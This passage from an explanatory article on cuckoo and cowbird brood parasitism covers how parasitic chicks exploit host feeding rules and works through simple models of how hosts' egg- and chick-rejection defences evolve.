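The researchers then put a loudspeaker beside the blackbird or thrush chick. When it played the calls of a cuckoo or of a whole warbler brood, the warblers fed the chick as much as they fed a cuckoo. To check that the parents were not simply reacting to extra noise, the researchers also played calls at nests with ordinary broods. The calls of one warbler chick did not change the parents' feeding, but cuckoo calls and brood calls both increased it.

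| What the reed warblers had in the nest | Calls per second | How much they fed it |
|---|---|---|
| One reed warbler chick | 0.3 | Little |
| Brood of reed warbler chicks | up to 3.6 | About as much as a cuckoo |
| One cuckoo chick | 5.6 | About as much as a brood |
| One blackbird or song thrush chick | about 1 | About as much as one reed warbler chick |
| One blackbird or song thrush chick, with cuckoo or brood calls from a loudspeaker | not given | About as much as a cuckoo |

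These results fit the combined rule. A cuckoo chick has only one mouth, so it shows less mouth area than a brood, but it calls faster. If the rates in the table are typical, about two extra calls a second make up for the missing mouth area.

Kilner and Davies (1999), in *How selfish is a cuckoo chick?*, considered other explanations for the rapid calling. They found that the cuckoo's begging varied with its hunger and served only to get food, not to stop hosts from rejecting the chick. Cuckoos also did not seem to need more food than a host brood, since they grew no faster than four reed warblers and more slowly than a blackbird chick of similar size. Kilner and Davies expected cuckoos to be greedier than host chicks, since they have no siblings in the nest to consider. The cuckoos got more food than host broods by one measure of need, but not by another.

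Cuckoo chicks may adjust their calls to the host species that raises them. Butchart, Kilner and colleagues (2003) found that cuckoos do not copy the notes of their hosts' chicks, though their call rates seem to be adjusted to the host. *Tricking Parents* (2021), a review of how parasitic chicks obtain care, describes an experiment in which Madden and Davies moved cuckoo eggs and hatchlings from reed warbler nests to dunnock nests. The chicks developed calls like those of cuckoos that dunnocks normally raise. Dunnocks and reed warblers each brought more food when they heard the calls of cuckoos raised by their own species. The chicks may learn which calls bring the most food. Other researchers have since found no difference in calls between cuckoos from reed warbler and great reed warbler nests, so this adjustment may not be general.

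### False mouths

The Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo chick also evicts its nestmates, so it too has only one mouth to show. It has a bare yellow patch on each wing, very similar in colour to the inside of its mouth. Tanaka, Morimoto and Ueda (2005) reported in *Yellow wing-patch of a nestling Horsfield's hawk cuckoo Cuculus fugax induces miscognition* that the chick raised and shook a wing almost every time a parent arrived with food, and that parents sometimes tried to put the food on the patch instead of in the mouth.

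Tanaka and Ueda (2005), in *Horsfield's Hawk-Cuckoo Nestlings Simulate Multiple Gapes for Begging*, dyed the patches black to test whether they affect feeding. The hosts, small songbirds called red-flanked bush robins, then brought less food. According to Live Science's *Murder and Deceit*, the researchers thought the patches did not look much like open mouths but that the nest was too dark for the parents to tell the difference. They also suggested that hawk-cuckoos use a visual signal because loud calls would attract predators, which often raid these nests.

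The dyeing experiment shows that the patches increase feeding, and the misplaced food suggests that parents can mistake a patch for a mouth. Neither result proves that the parents think they have more chicks. Tanaka, Morimoto and colleagues (2016) got mixed results when they changed the number of chicks in nests of a hawk-cuckoo host (*Equivocal Responses of Feeding Parents to Experimental Brood Sizes*), so it is unclear how much, if at all, these birds rely on brood size.

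### Letting the host's chicks beg

A brown-headed cowbird chick gets the parents to see several mouths more simply, by leaving the host's chicks alive. Kilner, Madden and Hauber (2004), in *Brood parasitic cowbird nestlings use host young to procure resources*, found that parents brought more food when a cowbird had host nestmates, and that these cowbirds grew faster than cowbirds raised alone.

Whether nestmates help depends on how much of the extra food the cowbird gets. Suppose parents bring T₀ meals a day to a lone cowbird and T to a mixed brood, and the cowbird takes a share s of the meals in the mixed brood. It does better with company when

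s × T > T₀

If a cowbird shared food equally with two host chicks, it would get a third of the meals, so it would eat more than it would alone only if its nestmates more than tripled the number of meals. Innovations Report's *Parasitic cowbirds thrive with a less ruthless strategy than cuckoos* gives the cowbird's share as over 50%, so slightly less than a doubling would be enough. The cowbirds in that experiment were much bigger than their nestmates. A cowbird among larger host chicks would probably get a smaller share, and might then eat less than it would alone.

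Unlike a cuckoo, a lone cowbird does not seem able to get as much food as a whole brood of host chicks. Rivers (2014) found that Bell's vireos, small North American songbirds, fed a lone cowbird less than a brood of four of their own chicks, even though cowbirds call rapidly. Sharing a nest with host chicks, as cowbirds do, works badly for a cuckoo, probably because, as Kilner told Sridhar, it is so much larger than its hosts.

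### A stronger signal or a copy of a brood

A supernormal stimulus is an artificial or exaggerated version of something that provokes a stronger response from an animal than the natural thing does. Davies gives the example of herring gulls, which preferred a model egg to one of their own when the model was slightly larger and more finely speckled.

Some biologists have thought of the cuckoo chick as a supernormal stimulus, a signal so strong that parents cannot resist it. Alternatively, the chick may imitate a normal brood well enough to get a normal response. If the chick is a supernormal stimulus, hosts should feed it more than they feed any brood of their own. If it is an imitation, they should feed it about as much as an ordinary brood.

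Reed warblers feed a cuckoo chick at about the rate they feed an average brood of their own. They can work harder, at least for a short time, and do so when researchers add chicks to their nests. This counts against the idea that hosts cannot resist a cuckoo chick. Honeyguides are African parasites whose chicks kill their nestmates, and a honeyguide chick also receives about as much food as a whole host brood.

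Even if a cuckoo chick could get more food, it might do better not to. Davies suggests that a cuckoo that drove its hosts too hard would depend on a feeding rate they have not evolved to sustain. The cuckoo also stays in the nest about six days longer than reed warbler chicks, so it gets more food in total even at the ordinary rate.

There may also be a limit to how much food a cuckoo can get by seeming to be a single extraordinary chick. One chick can only use so much food, so parents have had little reason to evolve a stronger response than their own hungriest, healthiest chick would need. A group of chicks can use more, so a cuckoo that seems to be several chicks can get more.

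The cuckoo's bright red mouth was once a favourite example of a supernormal stimulus. *Tricking Parents* reports that researchers dyed the mouths of chicks in the nests of three host species and found that the hosts did not favour redder ones. But the researchers judged the colours by human eyes, which cannot see ultraviolet light as birds can. Tanaka, Morimoto and colleagues (2011), in *Rethinking visual supernormal stimuli in cuckoos*, modelled how hawk-cuckoo chicks look to a bird and found that the wing patches, in particular, were more visible than a host chick's mouth. They did not test whether this leads hosts to feed a chick more.

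Great spotted cuckoo chicks grow up alongside the chicks of their magpie hosts. The cuckoos have white bumps on the roof of the mouth, which magpie chicks lack. When researchers painted the bumps red to match a magpie chick's mouth, the parents fed the cuckoos less often, and the cuckoos lost their advantage over their nestmates.

The common cuckoo fits neither description exactly. It calls faster than a whole brood, but its single mouth is a weaker visual signal than a brood's four, and the combination brings it a normal amount of food. The 1998 paper described the calls as mimicry of a brood, but a year later the same three researchers concluded that cuckoos succeed by tuning into what their hosts respond to, not by mimicking the brood's begging. Kilner told Sridhar that cuckoos "just tap into the existing rules" between parents and chicks.

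If this is right, the same calls may fail with parents whose rules are different. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, played begging calls for an hour at a time beside barn swallow nests in north-eastern China, where cuckoos rarely use swallows as hosts. Male swallows fed their chicks less often when they heard cuckoo calls than when they heard swallow chicks or nothing. Females also fed less when they heard calls from cuckoos raised in Oriental reed warbler nests. The researchers played the cuckoo calls a few decibels more quietly than the swallow calls, which might explain why parents fed less than they did with swallow calls, but not why they fed less than they did in silence. Only one of the recorded cuckoos came from a swallow's nest, so we can learn little from the results about whether cuckoos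 can adapt their calls to swallows.

### Where the rule goes wrong

In a nest without a parasite, the rule works well because every mouth belongs to one of the parents' own chicks. A larger area of open mouths means more or bigger chicks, and more calling means hungrier ones, so parents can feed the brood properly without counting the chicks or recognising any of them.

A host's own chicks also have little reason to call like a cuckoo. If one chick in a brood of four called fast enough to make its parents bring more food, its siblings would eat much of the extra, whereas a lone cuckoo eats all the food its calls bring. A strong chick that usually wins the competition for food might still gain by exaggerating its hunger, so ordinary nests may contain some false begging too.

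To avoid feeding a cuckoo at a brood's rate, a reed warbler would have to notice that one mouth is making too much noise, and limit its feeding to what the number of chicks it sees could use. A single warbler chick calls about 0.3 times a second, so one mouth and 5.6 calls a second should not occur together in a warbler's own nest. The loudspeaker experiments suggest that reed warblers do not do this. A thrush chick beside a loudspeaker also combines one mouth with the noise of a brood, and the warblers responded by bringing more food.

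If the hawk-cuckoo's hosts take the chick's wing patches for mouths, they would need not only to count mouths but also to tell a patch of skin from an open mouth during a short visit to a dim nest. Any host could avoid the problem by recognising the chick as foreign, but learning to recognise chicks is also risky.

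## How strongly selection acts on a rarely used defence

A host could avoid raising a cuckoo by rejecting the egg, rejecting the chick, or refusing to feed a single chick as much as a whole brood. Each defence helps only in nests where a cuckoo has laid, and most nests have no cuckoo egg. Selection therefore favours a defence only through the few hosts that use it. How quickly it spreads depends on how many of these hosts there are and whether the defence does harm in the other nests.

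### The life-dinner principle and the rare-enemy effect

An adaptation in one species can change the selection on another, which may then evolve a counter-adaptation. In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Dawkins and Krebs described how this can escalate into an arms race and asked what might give one side the advantage. One of their answers was the life-dinner principle, that a lineage under strong selection may out-evolve one under weak selection. When a fox chases a rabbit, the rabbit may lose its life but the fox can lose only its dinner, so selection for speed is stronger in rabbits.

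Dawkins and Krebs used brood parasites and their hosts as their example of a lopsided arms race between species. A cuckoo's egg dies if the host throws it out, whereas a host that keeps the egg loses a brood but may live to breed again. The gap is often wider in other kinds of parasitism. According to Frozen Evolution, a website on evolutionary theory, parasites usually do better if their host survives, so a host typically suffers only some loss of fitness. By contrast, a reed warbler that raises a cuckoo may lose half of its lifetime's young, which is much closer to the cuckoo's loss of its life.

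Every cuckoo descends only from cuckoos that fooled a host, since none of them could have grown up otherwise, but many of a reed warbler's ancestors never had a cuckoo's egg in the nest. Selection for a defence that has drawbacks is weak when few individuals meet the enemy, which Dawkins named the rare-enemy effect in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982).

The experiments at Wicken Fen allow a rough comparison of selection on cuckoos and on their hosts. In 1985–86 the reed warblers there kept 26% of the model eggs that looked unlike their own and 96% of those painted to resemble them. If they treated real eggs the same way, a cuckoo with well-matched eggs would have had more than three times as many accepted as a cuckoo with poorly matched eggs. A cuckoo whose eggs closed only a tenth of that gap in acceptance would still have had about 27% more accepted. By the method set out below, a reed warbler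 that rejected cuckoo eggs without ever making a mistake would have gained about 20% over one that accepted them, even in a year when cuckoos laid in 24% of nests.

Selection on the cuckoo's egg is this strong only where hosts reject odd eggs, which dunnocks do not.

### How fast rejection would spread

The reed warbler figures from the earlier calculation can illustrate how long a gene for rejection would take to spread, but the result is not an estimate for any real population.

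Suppose that a pair has four eggs, that an acceptor loses all of them in a parasitised nest, and that a rejecter saves 2.5. Suppose also that the rejecter never makes a mistake in any nest. If p is the parasitism rate, the average number of eggs left is

acceptor: 4(1 − p)

rejecter: 4(1 − p) + 2.5p

The rejecter's relative advantage, which biologists write as s, is the difference divided by the acceptor's average:

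s = 2.5p / 4(1 − p)

At a parasitism rate of 5%, s is about 3.3%, which means the rejecter gains one extra egg for every eight nests. At 0.5%, s is about 0.3%, or one extra egg for every 80 nests.

If the gene has frequency q, its odds, q / (1 − q), grow by a factor of 1 + s each generation, so the natural logarithm of the odds grows by about s when s is small. As the gene spreads from 0.1% of the population to 99%, its odds rise from 1:999 to 99:1, which increases the logarithm by 11.5. This takes about 11.5 / s generations, or about 350 at 5% parasitism and 3,700 at 0.5%.

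If reed warblers first breed at a year old, and between 33% and 52% of adults survive each year, a generation lasts about one and a half to two years. The spread would then take about 500 to 700 years at the higher rate and 5,500 to 7,700 years at the lower.

Several simplifications make these times too short:

- The calculation treats each carrier of the gene as a rejecter. If birds needed two copies to reject, hardly any carrier would do so while the gene was rare, and the early spread would be far slower.
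- If only females eject eggs, the gene has no effect in males, which halves the strength of selection and doubles the time.
- The parasitism rate stays constant. As Takasu (1999), in *The role of theoretical models explaining the relationships between brood parasites*, points out, a specialist parasite can raise young only in the nests of acceptors, so its numbers fall as rejecters spread, and the rejecters' advantage falls too.
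- The cuckoo's egg stays the same. If it came to match the host's eggs, rejecters would find it harder to pick out.

The relevant parasitism rate, p, is an average over the area in which birds interbreed, because they carry genes between populations. Lindholm (1999), in *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism*, found that four British populations of reed warblers differed in parasitism, but that young birds settle far enough from where they hatched to keep the populations genetically mixed. A gene for rejection at a heavily parasitised site such as Wicken Fen in 1985 would therefore have spread at a speed set more by the British average of 6% than by the local rate.

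### What mistakes do to the advantage

A rejecter that sometimes throws out its own eggs does so mostly in nests without a cuckoo, because nearly all nests are without one. In such a nest, a reed warbler's mistake costs 1.2 eggs on average. If a rejecter makes mistakes in a share e of unparasitised nests, its advantage disappears when

1.2e(1 − p) = 2.5p

At a parasitism rate of 5%, this happens when e is about 11%. At 0.5%, it happens when e is about 1%, or roughly one mistake in every 96 unparasitised nests.

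| Parasitism rate | Advantage of an error-free rejecter | Generations to spread from 0.1% to 99% | Error rate that cancels the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.6% | about 80 | 52% |
| 5% | 3.3% | about 350 | 11% |
| 0.5% | 0.3% | about 3,700 | 1% |

Mistakes also slow the spread even when they are too rare to stop it. At 5% parasitism, an error rate of 10% reduces the rejecter's advantage from 3.3% to 0.3%, and the spread takes about 4,000 generations instead of 350. These figures assume that rejecters always pick the right egg in a parasitised nest. If they fail in 30% of those nests, as reed warblers do with well-matched eggs, the error rates that cancel the advantage fall to about 8% and 0.7%.

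Error rates this low are very hard to measure. Lotem and colleagues could establish only that great reed warblers eject one of their own eggs in fewer than 14% of unparasitised nests, so it is unclear whether rejection would benefit hosts overall at 5% parasitism. To rule out an error rate of 1% with reasonable confidence, a researcher would have to follow about 300 unparasitised nests and see no mistakes.

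Britton (2009), in *Evolution in a host-parasite system*, puts the same point in general terms by separating two kinds of cost. A parasite-dependent cost arises only when the parasite is present. The half egg that a reed warbler cracks while ejecting a cuckoo's egg is an example. A parasite-independent cost arises whether or not there is a parasite, as when a host ejects its own egg from a nest that no cuckoo has visited. In Britton's model, a defence pays when

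(1 − g)φp > (1 − θ)(1 − p)

Here g is the share of parasitised hosts that fail to defend themselves, φ is the payoff from a successful defence as a fraction of the payoff from an undisturbed nest, and θ is the payoff to a host with the defence in an unparasitised nest, as a fraction of the payoff to a host without it. For the error-free reed warbler, g is 0, φ is 2.5/4 and θ is 1.

If θ is 1, the right side is zero and selection favours the defence at any parasitism rate above zero. Parasite-dependent costs make φ smaller and selection weaker, but selection still favours the defence because these costs shrink along with the benefit as parasites become rarer. Any parasite-independent cost, however small, raises the critical parasitism rate above zero.

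When parasites are rare, a defence that does no harm in unparasitised nests still spreads, but perhaps too slowly for anyone to see. A defence that does some harm there may never spread. Britton also finds that when a host species raises few young, parasites may never become common enough to make such a defence worthwhile, however rich the habitat, because the hosts could not maintain their numbers under parasitism that heavy.

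Cuckoo hosts face this problem at the chick stage too. Grim (2006), in *The evolution of nestling discrimination by hosts of parasitic birds*, compared the published explanations for why hosts so rarely reject foreign chicks and concluded that weak selection from rare parasites was the most likely general one. Britton adds that one defence can also make a second not worth having, which he calls strategy-blocking.

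### When chance outweighs selection

Even a gene with an advantage can disappear by chance. Some birds die in storms or lose nests to predators whatever genes they carry, so the frequency of a gene varies at random from one generation to the next, a process known as genetic drift. The blog post *Fruit of Preterition* gives a common rule of thumb for when selection is strong enough to overcome drift:

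s × Nₑ ≥ 1

Nₑ is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population in which chance would have as much influence as in the real one. It is usually smaller than the actual number of birds. The exact threshold varies with the model, but under the rule small advantages matter only in large populations.

An error-free rejecter's advantage of 3.3% passes this test in an effective population of about 30, and an advantage of 0.3% passes it at about 320. Most hosts are much more numerous, so drift alone would not stop an established gene for rejection. Drift would matter more where mistakes cancelled nearly all of the advantage. If a rejecter at 0.5% parasitism made mistakes in 0.9% of unparasitised nests, its net advantage would be about 0.04%, which would pass the test only in an effective population above 2,000.

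Drift is a bigger obstacle while the gene is new, because its few carriers can easily die without leaving young. Under a standard approximation that J. B. S. Haldane derived in 1927, a new mutation with a small advantage s has a chance of about 2s of escaping early loss. About one in 15 new mutations for error-free rejection would survive at 5% parasitism, and about one in 160 at 0.5%. The population would have to wait for the same kind of mutation to arise many times.

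A mutation that helps birds reject parasitic eggs takes longer to appear in a small population, because fewer birds are born. Cowbirds badly harmed Kirtland's warbler, a North American songbird that numbered only about 400 in the early 1970s by Harold Mayfield's count. A warbler that rejected cowbird eggs would have had a large advantage, so the main difficulty would have been for such a warbler to appear at all.

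Cuckoos are also much scarcer than their hosts. A thousand host nests at 5% parasitism hold 50 cuckoo eggs, which about six females could lay. Useful mutations therefore appear less often in cuckoos, and chance has more effect on their evolution, which offsets some of the advantage that the life-dinner principle gives them.

Birds remove droppings, broken shells and other debris from their nests, and Stephen Rothstein suggested that egg rejection evolved from this habit. If so, many species may already have the genetic variation that selection needs, and the wait for a mutation could be much shorter.

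### Rothstein's and Kelly's models of the spread

In a 1975 account of the cowbird's hosts, Rothstein treated the wait for a mutation as the slow part of evolving rejection. According to Takasu, Rothstein proposed that acceptor species lack the genes for rejection, and that once such genes appear they spread until every bird has them. This proposal assumes that rejection is beneficial from the start, and it would explain why cowbird host species tend to be either almost all acceptors or almost all rejecters.

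Under heavy parasitism, a gene for rejecting eggs could plausibly spread quickly. Suppose a small host fledges 3.5 young from an unparasitised nest, one from a nest with a cowbird in it, and three if it rejects the cowbird's egg. At a parasitism rate of 28%, as in Missouri's indigo buntings, an acceptor would average 2.8 young and a rejecter 3.36, an advantage of 20%. The gene would go from 0.1% to 99% in about 60 generations. Only about 12 of those would be spent between 25% and 75%, the range in which Davies would class the species as intermediate.

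At 5% parasitism by cuckoos, the same passage through the intermediate range would take about 67 generations, and at 0.5% it would take about 700. If many species were evolving from accepting to rejecting, a survey would therefore find more cuckoo hosts than cowbird hosts in that range. Davies found this pattern in the tests he gathered, and he and Michael Brooke had suggested this explanation in 1989. The pattern could have other causes, though. In an intermediate species, each bird may adjust its behaviour to the risk, without one gene replacing another.

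Kelly's 1987 model explores how fast rejection spreads among hosts and how fast mimicry, the resemblance of the parasite's eggs to the host's, spreads among cuckoos. Once rejecters are common, odd-looking cuckoo eggs do badly, so better-matched eggs spread. Rejecters then make more mistakes and gain less, so rejection spreads more slowly or declines. The lag explanation requires a population to be partway through the change, with both acceptors and rejecters present and rejection still increasing.

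Egg mimicry could evolve even where hosts reject no eggs, because cuckoos themselves may select for it. Two cuckoos sometimes lay in the same nest, and since only one chick can survive, the second would benefit from removing the first one's egg. *An alternative population/genetics model for the evolution of egg mimesis* (1990) models how fast this removal would cause well-matched or hard-to-see eggs to spread, and combines the result with Kelly's model.

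In reed warbler nests, the hosts seem to matter far more than rival cuckoos. A second cuckoo visited only 14% of parasitised nests at Davies and Brooke's site, so even if it always removed the first cuckoo's egg, the loss would be much smaller than the 69% of poorly matched eggs that the warblers rejected. Davies also reports that cuckoos did not tend to pick out the earlier cuckoo's egg when they removed one, although the sample was small.

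### Defences that remain after the parasite has gone

If parasites disappear, a rejecter that makes no mistakes is neither better nor worse off than an acceptor, and Takasu notes that the frequency of rejection should then change only by drift. In a population with an effective size of 10,000, drift typically changes the frequency of a gene at 50% by about half a percentage point in a generation. Because these random changes partly cancel out, a change of ten percentage points would typically take about 400 generations.

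With the reed warbler's figures, if rejecters make mistakes in a fraction e of nests, selection acts against them with a strength of 1.2e / 4. If they make mistakes in 30% of nests, a gene for rejection would fall from 99% to 1% of the population in about 100 generations. At 10% of nests it would take about 300 generations, and at 1% about 3,000. So the time a defence survives without parasites is a clue to how much harm it does.

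#### Birds that people moved to islands

Zhang and colleagues cite the red-billed leiothrix, an Asian songbird and cuckoo host that people introduced to Hawaii, by their account 150 years ago. It still strongly rejects foreign eggs. If a generation lasts two years, about 75 generations have passed. Over that time, a gene for rejection that began at 99% would have fallen to about 8% if rejecters made mistakes in 30% of nests, but only to 91% if they made them in 10%. The leiothrix's continued rejection is therefore evidence against very frequent mistakes, but it is consistent with either moderately frequent mistakes or none.

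In Africa, village weavers' eggs vary widely in colour between females, but each female's eggs look much alike, which makes a foreign egg easier to spot. People took the species to islands without cuckoos, including Mauritius and Hispaniola. David Lahti found that eggs on the islands had become more varied within clutches and more alike between females. The island birds rejected fewer foreign eggs, but the difference disappeared once he allowed for the change in the eggs. The birds could still recognise an odd egg as well as their African relatives, but odd eggs no longer stood out as clearly.

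Egg colour and egg recognition may have changed at different speeds because they matter at different times. An egg's colour could affect its survival in every nest, for instance by making it easier or harder for a predator to see. The ability to recognise a foreign egg makes little difference until one appears, as long as the bird seldom mistakes its own eggs for foreign ones.

#### A former host with no known parasite

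No brood parasite uses the Australian reed warbler today, but it makes fine distinctions between eggs, as its parasitised relatives do. Chaumont, Langmore and Welbergen (2021), in *The ghosts of parasitism past*, tested whether it also defends its nest against adult parasites. They placed 3D-printed models of several parasitic species at nests, and the warblers used defences that biologists consider useful only against brood parasites. The birds did not distinguish between the species, so the researchers could not tell from their behaviour which one had parasitised them in the past. Chaumont and colleagues suggest that hosts may have to learn from experience to tell parasites apart.

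The warbler has apparently kept defences it no longer needs, at two stages of nesting. Nobody knows which parasite was responsible or when it stopped parasitising the warbler, so we can't tell from this case how quickly the warbler loses unused defences.

#### Falling rejection without genetic loss

Rejection may fall only because individual birds reject less while cuckoos are scarce, as at Wicken Fen, so a fall does not necessarily mean that the defence is disappearing. This plasticity probably also explains why Lindholm's four British populations rejected more model eggs where parasitism was higher. Davies and Brooke found that wagtails and pipits in Iceland, where there are no cuckoos, rejected fewer eggs than those in Britain. They first took the difference to be genetic, but Davies later accepted that plasticity might explain it. Plasticity could also help a defence to persist, because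 a bird that stops rejecting when cuckoos are absent also stops making mistakes.

Davies reports that species cuckoos could never have used, because they nest in holes or feed their chicks on seeds, show little or no rejection of odd eggs. Species with no parasite now therefore differ depending on whether they were parasitised in the past. This may be why the present parasitism rate is a poor guide to how strongly a species rejects.

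#### Buntings with few cuckoos

Zhang and colleagues found that three bunting species in China reject most blue model eggs even though few of their nests are parasitised. The parasitism rate was below 1% in yellow-throated and south rock buntings. In crested buntings, one nest in 25 was parasitised, and the researchers could not identify the parasite. Yellow-throated buntings rejected blue model eggs in 25 of 28 nests, south rock buntings in 32 of 36 and crested buntings in all 16. Yellow-throated buntings also rejected red eggs in 10 of 13 nests, and south rock buntings did so in 14 of 17.

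Based on the reed warbler's figures, selection favours rejection at the south rock bunting's parasitism rate of 0.45% only if the birds make mistakes in fewer than about 1% of unparasitised nests. The buntings may make so few mistakes that even this little parasitism maintains the defence. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that cuckoos once used these species heavily and that the birds have kept the ability since. Neither explanation is certain, because there is no record of past parasitism and nobody has measured the buntings' error rates.

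Nest cleaning is another possibility. Buntings nest on the ground, where predators are a greater danger, and removing conspicuous objects may make a nest harder to find. A bird that threw out odd eggs for this reason would benefit whenever a strange object turned up in its nest, not only when it was parasitised. But birds that clean their nests this way mainly remove objects that are not egg-shaped, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether nest cleaning leads the buntings to reject eggs.

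## Why hosts that reject foreign eggs accept foreign chicks

Hosts reject foreign chicks much less often than foreign eggs. A reed warbler that throws out an odd-looking egg will feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like its own young. The chick should be easier to notice than the egg, since it grows to several times the adult warblers' weight and stays in the nest for nearly three weeks.

Biologists have two main explanations. Learning to recognise chicks may do a host more harm than good, because a host that learns to treat a foreign chick as its own will later reject its real chicks. Alternatively, egg rejection may leave so few foreign chicks that a second defence is not worth having. A few hosts do reject chicks, and biologists can study them to help test both explanations.

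### Learning from the first brood

In 1993, Arnon Lotem proposed that learning could explain why hosts reject foreign eggs but accept foreign chicks. His model assumes that a host imprints on its first brood and from then on rejects chicks that look different. According to his summary in *Publications with abstracts*, the model shows that learning to recognise eggs can benefit a host, although learning to recognise chicks may not.

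A young host's first clutch consists mostly of its own eggs, even if a cuckoo has laid there, so a bird that mistakenly learns to accept the cuckoo's egg also learns to accept its own. It is then no worse off than a host that accepts every egg.

A cuckoo chick is alone in the nest within a few days of hatching. A host that learns what its chicks look like from such a brood learns to recognise only the cuckoo as its own, and treats its own chicks as foreign when they hatch the next year.

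Three quantities are enough to show the trade-off in a simplified version of the model:

- p is the parasitism rate.
- V is the value to the host of a brood of its own chicks.
- b is what the host gains by abandoning a cuckoo chick instead of raising it.

With probability p, a learner's first nest contains a cuckoo, and the bird learns the wrong chick. It then loses V in every later nest without a cuckoo, which is a share 1 − p of them. With probability 1 − p, the first nest has no cuckoo, and the bird learns its own chicks. It then gains b in every later nest with a cuckoo, which is a share p. In all other nests, a learner does the same as a bird that accepts every chick. The average effect of learning on each later nest is therefore

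(1 − p) × p × b − p × (1 − p) × V = p(1 − p)(b − V)

The factor p(1 − p) is positive at any parasitism rate between 0 and 100%, so learning is harmful at all of these rates if V is greater than b. At 5% parasitism, correct recognition helps in 4.75% of later nests and misimprinting does harm in another 4.75%. At 40% parasitism, each figure is 24%. When cuckoos are more common, a host that learns has more chances to use a correct template, but it is also more likely to have learned the wrong one.

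V is normally much greater than b. A host that abandons a lone cuckoo chick saves none of its own young, because the cuckoo has already thrown them out of the nest. It saves only the time and effort of raising the cuckoo, which takes about five weeks.

#### If the host can nest again

The time saved is worth more if the host can use it for a second nest. If a second nest produces, on average, a share r of what an undisturbed first nest does, a host that correctly rejects a cuckoo chick gains b = rV.

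A misimprinted host that throws out its own chicks can also nest again, but if it keeps the same template it will throw out the second brood too, so it still loses V. Since r is less than 1, learning still does more harm than good.

The result changes if a host that has rejected one brood accepts whatever hatches in its second nest that season. A misimprinted host then loses only V − rV, and learning is better than accepting every chick when

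rV > V − rV

which means that r has to be above one half.

Great reed warblers might meet this condition. The second nests in the Japanese study give an r of about 0.66, allowing for the few birds that did not nest again. But the birds in that study lost their nests while they still had eggs. A host that has waited for a chick to hatch starts again later in the season, so its r would be lower. It would also accept a cuckoo in its second nest.

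### When host and parasite chicks grow up together

Cowbird chicks do not evict the host's chicks, so a host whose first brood includes a cowbird usually sees its own chicks too. If it learns both kinds as its own, it will accept both in later broods and do no worse than a host that accepts every chick. A host that learned only its own chicks can remove a cowbird and save some of its brood.

Sometimes, though, the host's chicks die before the host has learned them. Let k be the share of parasitised first nests in which the host learns only the parasite, and let G be the gain from removing a parasitic chick later. The average effect of learning becomes

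p(1 − p)(G − kV)

For an evicting parasite such as the common cuckoo, k is close to 1 and G is only the time saved, b, which gives the earlier result. For a cowbird host, k can be much smaller and G much larger. In the yellow warbler, for example, G could be as much as 2.5 young out of a normal brood of about 3.5. Learning would then be worthwhile unless the warbler learned only the cowbird in more than about 70% of parasitised first nests.

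Lotem's model therefore predicts that chick rejection should occur mainly where host and parasite chicks grow up together, and he thinks the known cases fit. But *When will rejection of parasite nestlings by hosts of nonevicting avian brood parasites be favored?*, which also models imprinting, points out that hosts of non-evicting parasites generally accept foreign chicks too. Misimprinting can explain this only if k is high. For cowbirds, k may be high because their eggs tend to hatch before the host's, so a host that learned from the first chick it saw would often imprint on a cowbird.

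#### How coots avoid the mistake

The American coot, a water bird, lays eggs in other coots' nests as well as raising its own broods, so the parasite and host are the same species. Shizuka and Lyon (2010) found that coot parents learn to recognise their chicks from the first to hatch in a brood, and discriminate against later chicks that do not match.

When the researchers gave parents other coots' chicks as the first of the brood, the parents rejected their own. Lotem's model assumes this error, and the experiment shows that birds can make it. The error is uncommon in natural coot nests because the host's eggs usually hatch before the parasite's. This hatching order keeps k low in the formula.

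Coots learn a new template each year. *How to learn to recognize conspecific brood parasitic offspring* used results from the coot experiments to estimate the benefit of rejecting chicks and the harm of a wrong template, then compared ways of learning. The differences in payoff did not fully explain why coots relearn the template each year, so the theory is incomplete even for the species that fits it best.

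### Hosts that reject cuckoo chicks

Several hosts of evicting parasites reject chicks, which they should not do if their only method were to imprint on the first brood.

#### Superb fairy-wrens

The superb fairy-wren, a small Australian songbird that builds a domed nest, does not recognise the eggs of its main parasite, Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, but it deserts some of the chicks. Langmore, Hunt and Kilner (2003) reported in *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection of brood-parasitic young* that fairy-wrens abandoned about 40% of these chicks and every chick of the shining bronze-cuckoo, which seldom lays in their nests.

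Fairy-wrens seem to desert a nest in response to two cues, a chick that is alone in the nest and begging calls that do not sound like a fairy-wren's. Chicks' calls develop a definite structure only at three or four days old, and by then the cuckoo has evicted the fairy-wrens' young. Desertion therefore cannot save the brood, but the pair can start another in the same season.

Not all fairy-wrens do this. Brooker and Brooker studied the splendid fairy-wren, a close relative, in Western Australia for 17 years. This bird accepts both the eggs and the chicks of the same cuckoo species.

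#### Gerygones

Gerygones are small warblers of Australia and the Pacific. Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, discusses two studies that filmed gerygones picking up live little bronze-cuckoo chicks and dropping them out of the nest. In one, by Tokue and Ueda, the hosts removed the cuckoo almost as soon as it hatched and never removed their own chicks by mistake. In the other, by Sato and colleagues, hosts sometimes made mistakes. Both samples were small, and Grim notes that birds also remove sick chicks, so researchers need to check that the cuckoos were healthy.

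Attisano, Sato and colleagues (2018), in *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system*, found shining bronze-cuckoo eggs in 30 of 190 fan-tailed gerygone nests (16%) in New Caledonia. The gerygones accepted all the eggs but usually ejected the cuckoo chick within 24 hours of hatching. The researchers never saw a gerygone eject its own chick.

The researchers replaced the cuckoo eggs in eight nests with models and hatched the real eggs in an incubator so that they could photograph the newly hatched cuckoos before the host parents could remove them. They returned the chicks to gerygone nests the day they hatched and filmed the parents' response.

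Gerygone chicks in New Caledonia are either bright or dark, and some broods contain both. Attisano and colleagues calculated how the chicks would look to a bird and found that bright and dark gerygone chicks differed more from each other than the cuckoo did from the kind it looked like. A parent that accepted both kinds of its own chick by appearance alone should therefore accept the cuckoo too. Gerygones accurately tell cuckoos from their own chicks, which suggests that they also use smell or sound, although the analysis of skin colour included only three cuckoos.

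In Lotem's model, gerygones gain more by ejecting the cuckoo early, before it has evicted anything. They save most of a brood, so G is close to V instead of being only the time saved. The cuckoos in the Australian studies also hatched shortly after the hosts' chicks, so parents had a brief chance to learn from their own young first. Grim thinks learning is unlikely with so little exposure but does not rule it out. Alternatively, gerygones may have an inborn way of telling the chicks apart.

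#### Reed warblers that stop feeding

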